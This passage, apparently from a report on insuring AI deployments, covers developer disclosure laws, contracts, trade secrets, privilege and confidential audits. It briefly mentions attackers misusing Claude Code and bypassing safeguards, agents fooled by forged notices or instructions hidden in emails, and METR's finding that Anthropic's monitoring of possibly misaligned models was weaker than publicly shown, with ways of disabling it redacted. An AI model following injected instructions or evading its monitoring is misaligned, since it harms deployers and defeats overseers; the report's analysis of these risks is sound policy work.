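The company that builds a model may also know more about its misuse than the targets do. *"AI 사고, 감당 못한다"⋯앤트로픽의 '94쪽 경고'* (정, 2026) reports that in September 2025 a hacking group based in China used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and that some attempts succeeded. Each target could see only the attack on its own systems, but Anthropic could examine what the hackers did with its tool. Anthropic has also acknowledged that people have bypassed some of its safeguards and that others failed because of wrong settings. An insurer would want to know which safeguards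 were affected and for how long.

Finally, developers know what they plan to change. Suppose the retailer tests its agent in November and buys a one-year policy that starts in January. If the developer replaces the model at the end of April, the agent will spend the policy's last eight months running on a model that the retailer had not tested when it bought the policy.

### What developers already publish or hand over

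Deployers get some of this information from system cards, and laws in the European Union, California and New York now require developers to document more. The table shows who can see each document and when each duty applies.

| Channel | Who can see it | Main contents | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Anyone | Tests the developer chose to report, and known limits | Largely voluntary |
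| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Companies that build AI systems on the model | Intended tasks, usage policy, technical requirements, training data | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight, logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, after a postponement |
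| California's SB 53 | The public, except for incident reports to the state | Management and assessment of catastrophic risks | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public, except for incident reports to the state | Much the same as in California | 1 January 2027 |

A system card is the easiest of these to get and often the most useful. The retailer can use it to decide which weaknesses to test for, and an insurer can read it without asking permission. But the developer chooses what to report, and its tests can't cover the retailer's refund limits or instructions.

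Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on those models. The documentation has to give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, but the minimum contents listed in Annex XII are more basic. They include the model's architecture, its licence, the maximum size of its inputs and where its training data came from. An underwriter who read all of this might still not know how often the model makes things up. Article 53 also requires developers to record evaluation results, but in a separate file that they only have to show to regulators on request.

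The broad aim gives the retailer some room to ask for more. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, they answer further requests from companies building on their models, normally within 14 days, if those companies need the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their own systems. A request for all the test results would probably fail, but the retailer has a better chance if it asks whether the model tends to accept forged order numbers and whether the developer has tested for this, which an insurer would also want to know.

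Only some deployers can use this route. The retailer built its agent on a developer's model and runs the agent under its own name, so the retailer probably counts as a "provider" of an AI system under the Act, with a right to the documentation. A small shop that subscribes to a ready-made chatbot doesn't count as a provider. Its vendor can demand the documentation from the developer, but Article 53 doesn't oblige the vendor to pass it on. The insurer has no right to the documentation in either case.

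Article 13 is much closer to what an underwriter needs. It requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that state the system's tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, how people should oversee it and how to collect its logs. But Article 13 covers only uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, so it doesn't apply to the refund agent. It might apply to the online pharmacy's agent if that agent counts as a medical device.

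Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An employer that insures a hiring tool for 2027 therefore can't rely on Article 13.

California's SB 53 deals with much larger harms than an agent paying out $96,000 in false refunds overnight. It requires the biggest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

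Schwarcz and Wolff welcome SB 53 because reports of risks and incidents could produce the kind of data that cyber insurers never had. That may be true for insurers that cover catastrophes. But developers send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's annual summaries will be anonymous. The penalties are also small. Schwarcz and Wolff note a limit of $1 million, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, based on the quarterly figure of $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026).

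The RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It places the office that oversees developers in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurers. The department may therefore be well placed to notice when insurers misjudge a model's risk, though the Act gives insurers no right to read the reports.

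A developer that sells shares to the public must also disclose its risks to investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, and 정 counts 94 pages of risk factors in it. The commission doesn't vouch for a filing's accuracy, but investors can sue over false statements or important omissions, so a company has a strong reason to get it right. The risk of being sued also leads companies to write cautiously, which makes the filing less helpful to an underwriter. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, calls such documents "mostly repetitious boilerplate". The retailer's insurer can learn from press coverage of the filing that safeguards have failed, but not whether the retailer's agent depends on one of them.

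### What supply contracts can add

The retailer's contract with the developer could fill some of these gaps, but standard contracts mostly cover who pays. The usual liability cap leaves the retailer, and therefore its insurer, with most of a large loss. Anthropic's filing, however, discloses indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no cap, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. 정 also reports Anthropic's warning that courts may not uphold its limits on liability, and that it is unclear whether the developer or the user is responsible when an AI system loses money in a transaction the user requested.

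An indemnity also gives the insurer no information before a loss, and it may not work afterwards. *Managing AI Deployment Risks* (2026), written by two lawyers at Dentons and published by PLUS, an American professional liability association, explains why it may fail in discrimination cases. The paper is about insurers that buy AI tools, but the same reasoning applies to a retailer that buys a tool to screen job applicants.

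Many American courts don't let a company pass all its liability for discrimination to a supplier, because the company would then have less reason to obey the law. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court stopped a housing company from recovering its whole loss from the architect whose designs allegedly broke disability law. Some courts have allowed claims for part of the loss.

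A claim based on a promise to disclose may succeed even when a claim based on a promise to pay would fail. In *Clover Communities Beavercreek v. Mussachio Architects* (2023), another building owner was able to pursue its architect for breach of contract, alleging that the architect had broken a separate duty to inform it of "any deviations, defects or deficiencies". If courts treat AI contracts in the same way, a developer's promise to report known defects could be more useful to the retailer than a broad indemnity, and the retailer's insurer would benefit from it before anything went wrong.

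The Dentons lawyers recommend terms on regular retesting, audit rights and transparency about training data and how the tool works. For insurance purposes, the retailer should also ask for:

- 60 days' notice before the developer replaces or retires the model
- prompt notice of any serious flaw that could affect an agent that handles payments
- logs that the developer keeps long enough to investigate a claim
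- permission to share the developer's answers with brokers, insurers and reinsurers in confidence

The permission to share is easy to forget. Without it, the retailer could learn something material under a confidentiality agreement and then have to break either that agreement or its duty to the insurer.

### Can insurers force the information out?

Some people hope that insurers can get this information without a new law. The insurer would ask the retailer about the model, the retailer would ask its vendor, and the vendor would answer to avoid losing the sale. If enough insurers ask, developers will prepare the answers in advance.

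The Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers generally have good reasons to monitor customers. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it profits from every loss it prevents, which is why motor insurers offer safety training and use telematics, devices that record how a customer drives. Unlike a driver, who can choose to share her own driving data, the retailer can't choose to share the developer's test results, so the insurer has to influence the developer through the retailer.

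Insurers may never ask for this information. The application forms described earlier don't even have a question about which model an applicant uses, and an insurer worried about a model can exclude it from coverage. Even Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude risks they can't yet insure, and give losses from failures at model developers as an example.

An insurer that excludes such losses will still need the developer's information when a claim is disputed. Suppose the retailer's agent pays 600 false claims in the week after a model update. The insurer blames the update, which the policy excludes, while the retailer blames its own badly written instructions, which the policy covers. Trout and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce such an exclusion without logs that show the cause. The developer may hold some of those logs, but by then it has less reason to help because it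 could be sued.

If the insurer does ask, the retailer may not pass the question on. The person completing the form may have no contact at the developer. A shop with a ready-made chatbot has to ask a vendor, which may be renting the model and know little more than the shop does. British deployers have another reason to hesitate, because they must disclose anything material they learn. The insurer can reduce this problem by asking what the retailer asked its supplier about the model and what the supplier said, because a retailer that never asked would have to admit it.

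How a developer answers a retailer's questions depends on what it would lose if the retailer left. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A retailer that doesn't like one developer's answer has few alternatives of similar quality, and it would have to retest its agent after switching. Most developers wouldn't notice if it left. Mowshowitz reports quarterly revenue for Anthropic that works out to about $67 billion a year. A retailer that spends $100,000 a year with Anthropic provides about $1.50 of every $1 million of that revenue.

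Insurers could have more influence if businesses refused to use AI without cover. Trout and colleagues cite a survey by the Geneva Association in which more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. In another survey they cite, about 60% said they had slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. But businesses' spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, when insurers were selling very little cover that mentioned AI, which suggests that insurance hasn't been essential. Many buyers may have assumed that their existing policies would pay, so demand for AI could depend more on insurance as exclusions spread.

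Each of the three steps therefore works some of the time at best. If each worked half the time, independently of the others, only one question in eight would get an answer. The argument is more convincing for a bank that spends tens of millions of dollars on a model and can delay a contract until its insurer is satisfied than for the small shop, which accepts the vendor's terms by ticking a box.

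Insurers would have more influence with developers if they all asked the same questions. Together, 10,000 customers like the retailer would spend $1 billion a year on models. American insurers would need legal advice on how far they could cooperate, because their exemption from antitrust law doesn't cover boycotts. Agreeing on a set of questions is much safer legally than agreeing to refuse cover to a developer's customers.

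### Asking developers to answer insurers directly

It would be simpler for developers to give insurers this information directly than for thousands of deployers to ask the same questions and type out the same answers. Each developer could complete one standard form for every model it sells, covering test results, known weaknesses, safeguards and expected retirement dates. Insurers and their reinsurers could then read the form for any model a customer named. Market concentration makes developers hard to pressure, but it would help here, because three companies' forms would cover more than 80% of deployments.

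The small shop would benefit most. It would only need to find out which model its chatbot uses, and it could do that with one email to its vendor.

Trout and colleagues propose a different kind of direct disclosure, in which developers send insurers telemetry, which is automatically collected data about how a customer uses the model. With the retailer's consent, its insurer could see how many requests the agent made and whether the retailer had switched off a safety setting. Trout and colleagues expect this to come after a period of frequent hands-on testing, during which insurers would learn which safeguards matter. Telemetry would help an insurer check what the retailer told it, but because the data is mostly about the retailer, it wouldn't reveal a weakness the developer had found in its own model.

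Direct disclosure would also need rules about mistakes. If the developer wrongly tells the insurer that a filter blocks forged emails, the retailer has misrepresented nothing and shouldn't lose its cover. Policies should state this, since an insurer might otherwise argue that the developer's form was part of the retailer's application. The insurer might want to sue the developer instead, and the developer would probably refuse to take part unless the form limited its liability. A reasonable compromise would limit liability for honest mistakes but not for statements the developer knew were false.

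Developers have secrets to protect and no obligation to cooperate, so they would need a commercial reason to complete the form. The best one is that a good form might make a model easier for customers to insure, and so easier to sell. That reason is weak while insurers charge the same premium whichever model a customer uses, and insurers can't base premiums on the information until developers provide it. A few insurers that already sell affirmative AI cover could strengthen the incentive by offering better terms to customers of the first developer to take part.

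### How developers cover their own losses

Developers have to answer insurers' questions when they buy their own liability insurance. If OpenAI bought a policy under British law, it would owe the insurer its own duty of fair presentation, and its senior managers and safety staff know far more about its models than any deployer's staff do. How much insurers learn this way depends on how much insurance developers buy.

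The companies that build the models seem to buy little insurance compared with their possible losses. Insurance Journal (2025) summarized a Financial Times report that OpenAI, working with the broker Aon, had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person familiar with the policy said the real figure was much lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits it faced. PYMNTS quotes Kevin Kalinich of Aon as saying the market lacked "enough capacity for (model) providers".

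Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's cover comes from that one report and its unnamed sources, however many outlets repeated it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* adds that insurers had refused to provide comprehensive cover, and that OpenAI was considering insuring itself out of the roughly $60 billion it had raised. One option it discussed was a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures.

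The evidence about Anthropic is firmer. Sellers reports that insurance did not pay all of the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would pay some of it from its own funds. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's share filing, which says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. The filing also says that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe one. The warning confirms that Anthropic would bear much of the loss from such an incident. It doesn't show that Anthropic expects one, because companies list every serious risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

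Anthropic could absorb some very large losses. Mowshowitz estimates that it has $131 billion in cash, so a $1.5 billion settlement would take a little over 1% of that. He also estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, so not all of the cash is spare. Still, a company with that much cash can turn down an insurer that asks for too much information. It may reasonably prefer to go without $300 million of cover if getting it would mean revealing its most sensitive test results.

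Information that a developer gives its insurer also tends to go no further. The insurer receives it in confidence and has no reason to share it with the retailer's insurer, which may be a competitor. If the same company insures both, its underwriters for the retailer may be unable to see the developer's file. A captive would restrict the information further, because the developer would be disclosing its risks to its own subsidiary, although any outside reinsurer would still ask questions.

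Developers will probably buy more of some types of insurance. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' cover, which companies usually need when they sell shares to the public. But those insurers worry mainly about whether executives mislead investors, so they have little reason to ask how often the model approves a forged refund request.

Trout and colleagues suggest that developers could set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, to cover catastrophic losses. The commercial nuclear industry has something similar. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would want to know how careful the others were, and they all have the expertise to judge. A mutual could therefore get better answers than an ordinary insurer could. But fierce competitors would have to show each other their weaknesses, and the mutual would cover disasters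 rather than the losses that most deployers want to insure.

### Which remedy suits which information

| Remedy | What it could provide | Who it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms in supply contracts | Notice of changes and flaws, logs, answers about a specific use | Large deployers | Small customers can't negotiate |
| Direct disclosure to insurers | Test results and known weaknesses of each model | Small deployers and reinsurers | Developers don't have to take part |
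| The developer's own duty when it buys cover | Detailed facts about the developer's safety practices | The developer's insurers | Developers buy little cover, and the facts stay confidential |

A standard form for insurers is the best place for facts that are the same for every customer, such as a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in emails. The retailer's contract is better for matters that affect its own agent, such as how much notice the retailer gets before a change and who keeps the logs. Developers' own insurance is unlikely to help the retailer's insurer much while developers carry most of their risk themselves.

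None of this will give insurers everything they want soon, so they need a fair way to treat a retailer whose developer won't answer. Refusing cover would punish the retailer for something it can't control. The insurer can instead ask for limits that work however the model behaves, such as a daily cap on refunds enforced by the payment system. Such limits don't work for harm that nobody can cap in advance, such as harm from the online pharmacy's advice on doses, so there an insurer has good reason to insist on the developer's evidence, or on outside tests in its place, before it sells the policy.

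## Protecting trade secrets and sensitive findings

Suppose the retailer's insurer asks to read the report of its latest red-team test, and the retailer replies that the report is confidential. It could be worried about any of four things:

- A competitor could copy its fraud checks.
- A criminal could learn how to trick the agent.
- A customer who sues could use the report as evidence.
- The insurer also covers the retailer's biggest rival and could let something slip.

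These worries need different remedies. Removing the wording of successful attacks makes the report less useful to a criminal, but a customer's lawyer could still use it. A confidentiality agreement bars the insurer from showing the report to a competitor, but a court can still order the insurer to produce it.

### What counts as a trade secret

American companies can sue over stolen trade secrets under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The Act covers information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. EU Directive 2016/943, which Britain implemented before leaving the EU, has a similar test. The information must have commercial value because it is secret, its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and people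 who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have ready access to it.

Under both laws, a company can share a secret with staff, suppliers and insurers without losing protection, as long as they have to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data that a company had given to a regulator, the US Supreme Court explained that owners lose their rights when they disclose a secret to people with no obligation to protect it. If the retailer's underwriter has promised confidentiality but passes the fraud checks to a rival, the retailer can sue the underwriter. It can also sue the rival if the rival knew or should have known that the underwriter had received them in confidence.

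Careless handling is more likely than disclosure itself to destroy a trade secret's protection. The retailer might email the report to its broker before anyone has agreed to keep it confidential, and the broker might forward it to eight insurers. The confidentiality agreement might also expire after three years, while the secret is still valuable, and some American courts have held that the secret then loses its protection. A dispute over a claim can also expose information. When Travelers sued ICS, the public court papers showed what ICS had told Travelers about its security. A good agreement therefore covers reinsurers, has no end date for trade secrets and commits both sides to ask the court to seal those secrets in any lawsuit.

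Calling something a trade secret doesn't excuse a British deployer from disclosing it. Confidentiality isn't among the exceptions in section 3 of the Insurance Act, so a deployer that withholds a material test result without telling the insurer it exists breaches its duty. It can instead put the insurer on notice of the finding and offer the full report once the insurer has signed a confidentiality agreement.

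The information that companies have most reason to keep secret is rarely what an insurer needs.

| Item | How secret it really is | What the insurer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training methods | Very; a rival could copy the model or save years of research | Nothing |
| The agent's instructions and fraud checks | Fairly, although some agents reveal their instructions to persistent users | What they prevent, not their wording |
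| Private test questions | Very, until someone leaks them | How the tester chose them, with a few examples |
| Failure rates | Slightly; a rival can test a public chatbot itself | The figures |
| Incident counts | Slightly; they embarrass the company but give a rival little to copy | The figures, with causes and losses |

A retailer would have trouble persuading an American court that its 3% failure rate is a trade secret, because a rival could hardly make money from knowing it. The retailer has a better argument in Europe, where, under the directive's preamble, information is commercially valuable if its misuse would harm the holder's business interests. News of a high failure rate might do that. Detailed records of failure can be valuable in either place, because a rival that learns which three filters the retailer tried and abandoned doesn't have to spend money trying them.

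### Findings that could help attackers

A finding can be dangerous without being a trade secret. Suppose the retailer's agent approves any refund request that includes a certain forged delivery notice. Fraudsters could use that fact to claim refunds they aren't owed, even though it would be worth nothing to a competitor.

An insurer that collects such findings from thousands of customers becomes an attractive target for hackers. CNA, a large American insurer that sells cyber cover, suffered a ransomware attack in March 2021. The safest arrangement is for the insurer never to receive the details. To check whether a fix works, its specialist can watch the retailer's engineers repeat the attack and record only the result.

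Fixing the problem doesn't always make the details safe to share, because the same forged notice may still fool other companies' agents. The retailer should tell the developer or vendor before it puts the details in a document that several insurers will read.

AI models, as well as people, may exploit disclosed weaknesses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, including the limits of that monitoring. Anthropic left specific ways of disabling the monitoring out of the public version to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

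### What lawyers keep off the record

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Discovery is limited by attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made for the purpose of legal advice, and by work-product protection, which covers material prepared because of a lawsuit the company reasonably expects. Both can extend to a technical expert the lawyer hires. A company can lose attorney-client privilege by showing a protected document to an outsider.

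Companies can't always tell in advance whether a court will uphold these protections. After hackers stole data on 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank and its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, because the bank hadn't shown that it wouldn't have commissioned a similar report without the lawsuits.

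In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied how lawyers respond to this uncertainty. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They didn't record the interviews because recording made people uncomfortable, but one of the three researchers took notes each time. They later sent the participants a summary of the findings to check.

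None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report on a cyber incident, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least thoroughly documented. Several lawyers also avoided putting recommendations in writing, because a company that received nine and adopted three would look negligent if one of the other six could have prevented the next attack.

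Investigators almost never gave insurers anything in writing, even though the insurers were often paying for the investigation. Instead, lawyers usually answered insurers' factual questions by phone. One broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them keep copies or take screenshots. Insurers accepted this partly because they would have to pay if a leaked report helped someone win a lawsuit, and partly because they feared losing customers. Some admitted they wouldn't have known what to do with a forensic report.

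Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't show how common a practice is across the industry. But the lawyers were describing their own conduct, and investigators and insurers described it the same way, so there is little reason to doubt that the practice was widespread. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI liability could similarly lead insurers to bring in lawyers to limit lawsuits without making the AI any safer.

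### What a deployer risks by telling its insurer

American law treats tests before an incident differently from investigations afterwards. When the health insurer Premera Blue Cross was breached in 2015, it tried to withhold security audits from the two previous years. The court did not allow this, because the audits were a normal part of running the business. The retailer's November test of its refund agent is probably open to discovery for the same reason. Giving the result to an insurer creates another copy but doesn't take away any protection the retailer had.

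An investigation that the retailer's lawyers run after a serious failure may be privileged, and sharing it could waive the privilege. The "common interest" doctrine lets companies keep privilege over documents they share with someone who has the same legal interests, and courts generally apply it when a customer has sued and the liability insurer is paying for the defence. Schwarcz and colleagues found no case that settled whether the doctrine also protects a report shared with a cyber insurer. The argument for protection looks weaker still when the retailer is applying for a policy, because it and the insurer are then bargaining over a price.

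The retailer can avoid most of the problem by disclosing facts instead of its lawyers' documents. Privilege protects a communication but not the facts in it. The retailer can tell the insurer that its AI agent sent 40 customers' addresses to a stranger on 3 May, and that the retailer has since removed the agent's access to email, without handing over its lawyer's memo on who might sue.

### Would a protected channel hide evidence from victims?

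Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for a company's response to a cyber incident. It would cover internal discussions and outside experts' reports, whether or not a lawyer was involved, and the company could share the material with an insurer or regulator without losing the privilege. Insurers could then demand a full report before paying a claim. In return, companies would have to disclose standard facts about the breach. An independent investigator might collect these facts, as the payment card industry already requires after some breaches, or software might preserve the logs automatically.

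The exchange could work for AI, but only if injured people can still get the underlying evidence. Suppose the online pharmacy's agent tells a parent to give a child too much of a medicine. Under the proposal, the family's lawyer could still get the conversation, the agent's instructions and model version, earlier complaints and the pharmacy's tests, but not the pharmacy's own analysis of what went wrong. The family would then have to pay an expert to work out the cause. The expert may also need to rerun the model, which is impossible if the developer has retired it. A rule for AI should therefore require the pharmacy to keep the logs and settings, and require the developer to keep the model available for a time after a serious injury.

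A privilege without the disclosure duty would mostly hide evidence. The insurer couldn't be relied on to speak up for a family making a claim, because it would have to pay that claim.

The results of tests run before an incident should stay outside the protected channel. Otherwise a pharmacy that knew its agent gave wrong doses in 4% of tests could show the result to its insurer and hide it from the people it injured. Supporters of a wider privilege reply that companies will test less if plaintiffs can read the results. Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought this worry was largely theoretical in cybersecurity, although some lawyers had critical assessments toned down, and one asked for a bad report to stay "in draft form". The worry may be more serious for AI, because a test that measures wrong doses is much more direct evidence against the pharmacy than a general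 security audit would be against a hacked company. But insurers can counter the incentive to test less by refusing to cover untested agents.

### Leaks through a shared insurer

An insurer that specialises in AI cover for retailers will probably insure several competitors. Its underwriter could accidentally reveal one retailer's secrets to another in conversation. For example, the underwriter might ask, "Have you thought of blocking refunds to newly changed bank accounts?" because a competitor had described that check a week earlier. Brokers, reinsurers and outside testers who work for both companies could make the same mistake. The most sensitive information may be a plan, such as letting a retailer's AI agent negotiate prices from next spring.

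Pooled data can also reveal a contributor's confidential figures. If two retailers contribute their failure rates and the insurer publishes the average as 4%, the retailer with a 3% rate can work out that the other's is 5%. With ten contributors, each could work out only the average of the other nine. An insurer should therefore publish nothing about small groups.

Keeping customers' files completely separate would prevent useful warnings. If the retailer discovers that its model accepts forged emails, the insurer has good reason to warn every customer that uses the model. The agreement should let the insurer share such findings without naming their source, but forbid it to share a customer's fraud checks or plans.

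### What secrecy cost in Anthropic's case

Outsiders can rarely measure what they lose when a company withholds evidence, because they never see it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, provided an unusual comparison in autumn 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to the unpublished version.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. After seeing examples that the public report left out, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An underwriter who had read only the public report would have overrated that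 monitoring.

That kind of error can be expensive. Suppose the insurer believes that the retailer's reviewers catch 90% of wrong refunds, but unpublished records show that they catch 60%. Then 40% get through instead of 10%, so the losses are four times what the insurer expected.

Another omission concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two. METR's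 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk was low, but that the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic. It looked at internal performance data, computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Readers mostly couldn't judge the evidence for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration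 at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

That is a legitimate trade-secret reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly stated that none of the redacted material was important except where the report noted it. Readers can safely put more weight on a redacted report if it includes such a statement.

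The terms of the October review were less reassuring, because they let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, even though the review was critical. But someone reading a review published under such terms can't know whether the company has blocked others. An insurer should ask whether the company had a veto and whether it has ever used one.

### Ways to share information in confidence

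A written summary is the cheapest arrangement, and enough for most deployers. But the underwriter can't see what its author left out, and the summary alone proves only that the company was willing to make the statement. Nuclear operators have long had to satisfy insurers without publishing security details. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research with judges, lawyers and insurers which suggests that careful records of how an operator manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get, while keeping sensitive details private. An AI deployer's summary should list the documents it is based on and what it omits, so that the underwriter knows what to ask for.

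Companies selling a business use a data room, a secure website where named people can read documents but not download them, and which logs what each person opened. The insurer sees original documents instead of someone's account of them, but only the ones the retailer uploaded. A British retailer would also have to add a guide to the files, to avoid a data dump. The insurer keeps no copy, so the two sides could later disagree about what it saw. A neutral third party should therefore keep a sealed copy of the whole room until the policy and any claims have ended.

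An independent auditor can read everything and report only its conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would examine internal documents and systems, interview staff and check the company's claims about safety and security. The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version.

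The proposal by Brundage and colleagues has four assurance levels, which show how far to trust an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they describe as the best of current practice, for advanced AI in general, and think the leading developers should reach level 2 soon. At level 2, the auditor sees more secret information, relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organisation. At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they think levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Insurers therefore shouldn't treat a clean audit today as proof that the developer hid nothing.

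An auditor's conclusion is less reliable if the auditor is not independent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving to or from jobs at AI companies. They also want standard terms that stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency. Brundage's co-authors include Trout and staff of several organisations that test AI, which could gain work from the proposal. A conclusion such as "the safeguards are adequate" is also too vague for an insurer. The insurer should ask the auditor for a range, such as a failure rate between 2% and 5%, and for the same statement about withheld evidence that METR was able to make.

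Graded access gives each person only the information their job requires. The underwriter might read the summary, the reinsurer might receive only the figures, and one technical specialist might read the red-team report at the retailer's office under a stricter agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar rules within an audit team. They also suggest that an AI model could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for people to share. The retailer could run such a model on its own logs to answer the insurer's questions without showing the insurer any customer's messages, but the insurer would have to trust whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions. Graded access also slows the decision, and the specialist may be unable to explain to the underwriter why a report worried her.

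Cryptography can replace some of this trust, though less than it may seem. The retailer could put its test results through a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, and send the insurer only the string. Changing a single digit in the file would produce a different string. If the retailer adds random text to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can guess the contents, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. If there is a claim, the retailer hands over the file and the insurer recalculates the string. A match proves only that the retailer hasn't altered the results since it sent the string.

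A retailer can mislead its insurer by testing its AI agent many times and submitting only the best result. If the agent's true failure rate is 3%, a test of 500 requests will produce about 15 failures on average, but the best of 20 such tests will typically show about eight. The insurer can prevent this by requiring the retailer to register each test before running it.

Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data that went into it. In principle, a developer could prove that its model failed 3% of an agreed test without showing anyone the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the test, which is a serious obstacle for large models. The proof also covers only the calculation, so the insurer still wouldn't know whether the test resembled real refund requests or whether the retailer's staff were reviewing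 the refunds.

The small shop needs only a summary and a promise of confidentiality, since it has few secrets its insurer would want. The large retailer could also put its test results in a data room and let the insurer read its red-team report under supervision. The online pharmacy should expect an outside auditor to see everything, because a summary that left out one fatal failure could look like an honest one. A developer is the best candidate for a full audit, since its secrets are the most valuable and a single report could serve the insurers of thousands of deployers.

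## How insurers can check disclosures and turn them into prices

Suppose the retailer tells its insurer that its AI agent made a wrong promise, such as a discount the retailer doesn't offer, in 5 of 5,000 test conversations. The insurer has to decide whether to believe that figure and what to charge based on it, and most insurers have had little practice at either.

### What underwriters believe about their customers

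Trout and colleagues worry that underwriters are too relaxed, and they contrast confident underwriters at Lloyd's with businesses that mostly lack mature governance of AI agents. The original surveys support the worry but not the contrast.

Underwriters were more confident in their customers' precautions than the "nearly half" figure cited by Trout and colleagues suggests. The figure comes from the Lloyd's Market Association survey, which received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. The survey asked whether customers' precautions were adequate to prevent particular losses, such as bad professional advice from an AI tool. In 45% of responses, the precautions were called adequate in most cases, which is the "nearly half". Another 37% called them adequate to stop the loss from becoming severe, and 18% called them inadequate.

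They had little basis for this confidence. Many found the questions hard to answer, partly because they had few AI claims to learn from. In the scenario about professional advice, 89% rated customers' precautions as adequate, although a third didn't know whether customers tested their AI adequately. Some must have approved of precautions they knew little about. No scenario in the published analysis drew more than 19 responses, so 89% is at most 17 people.

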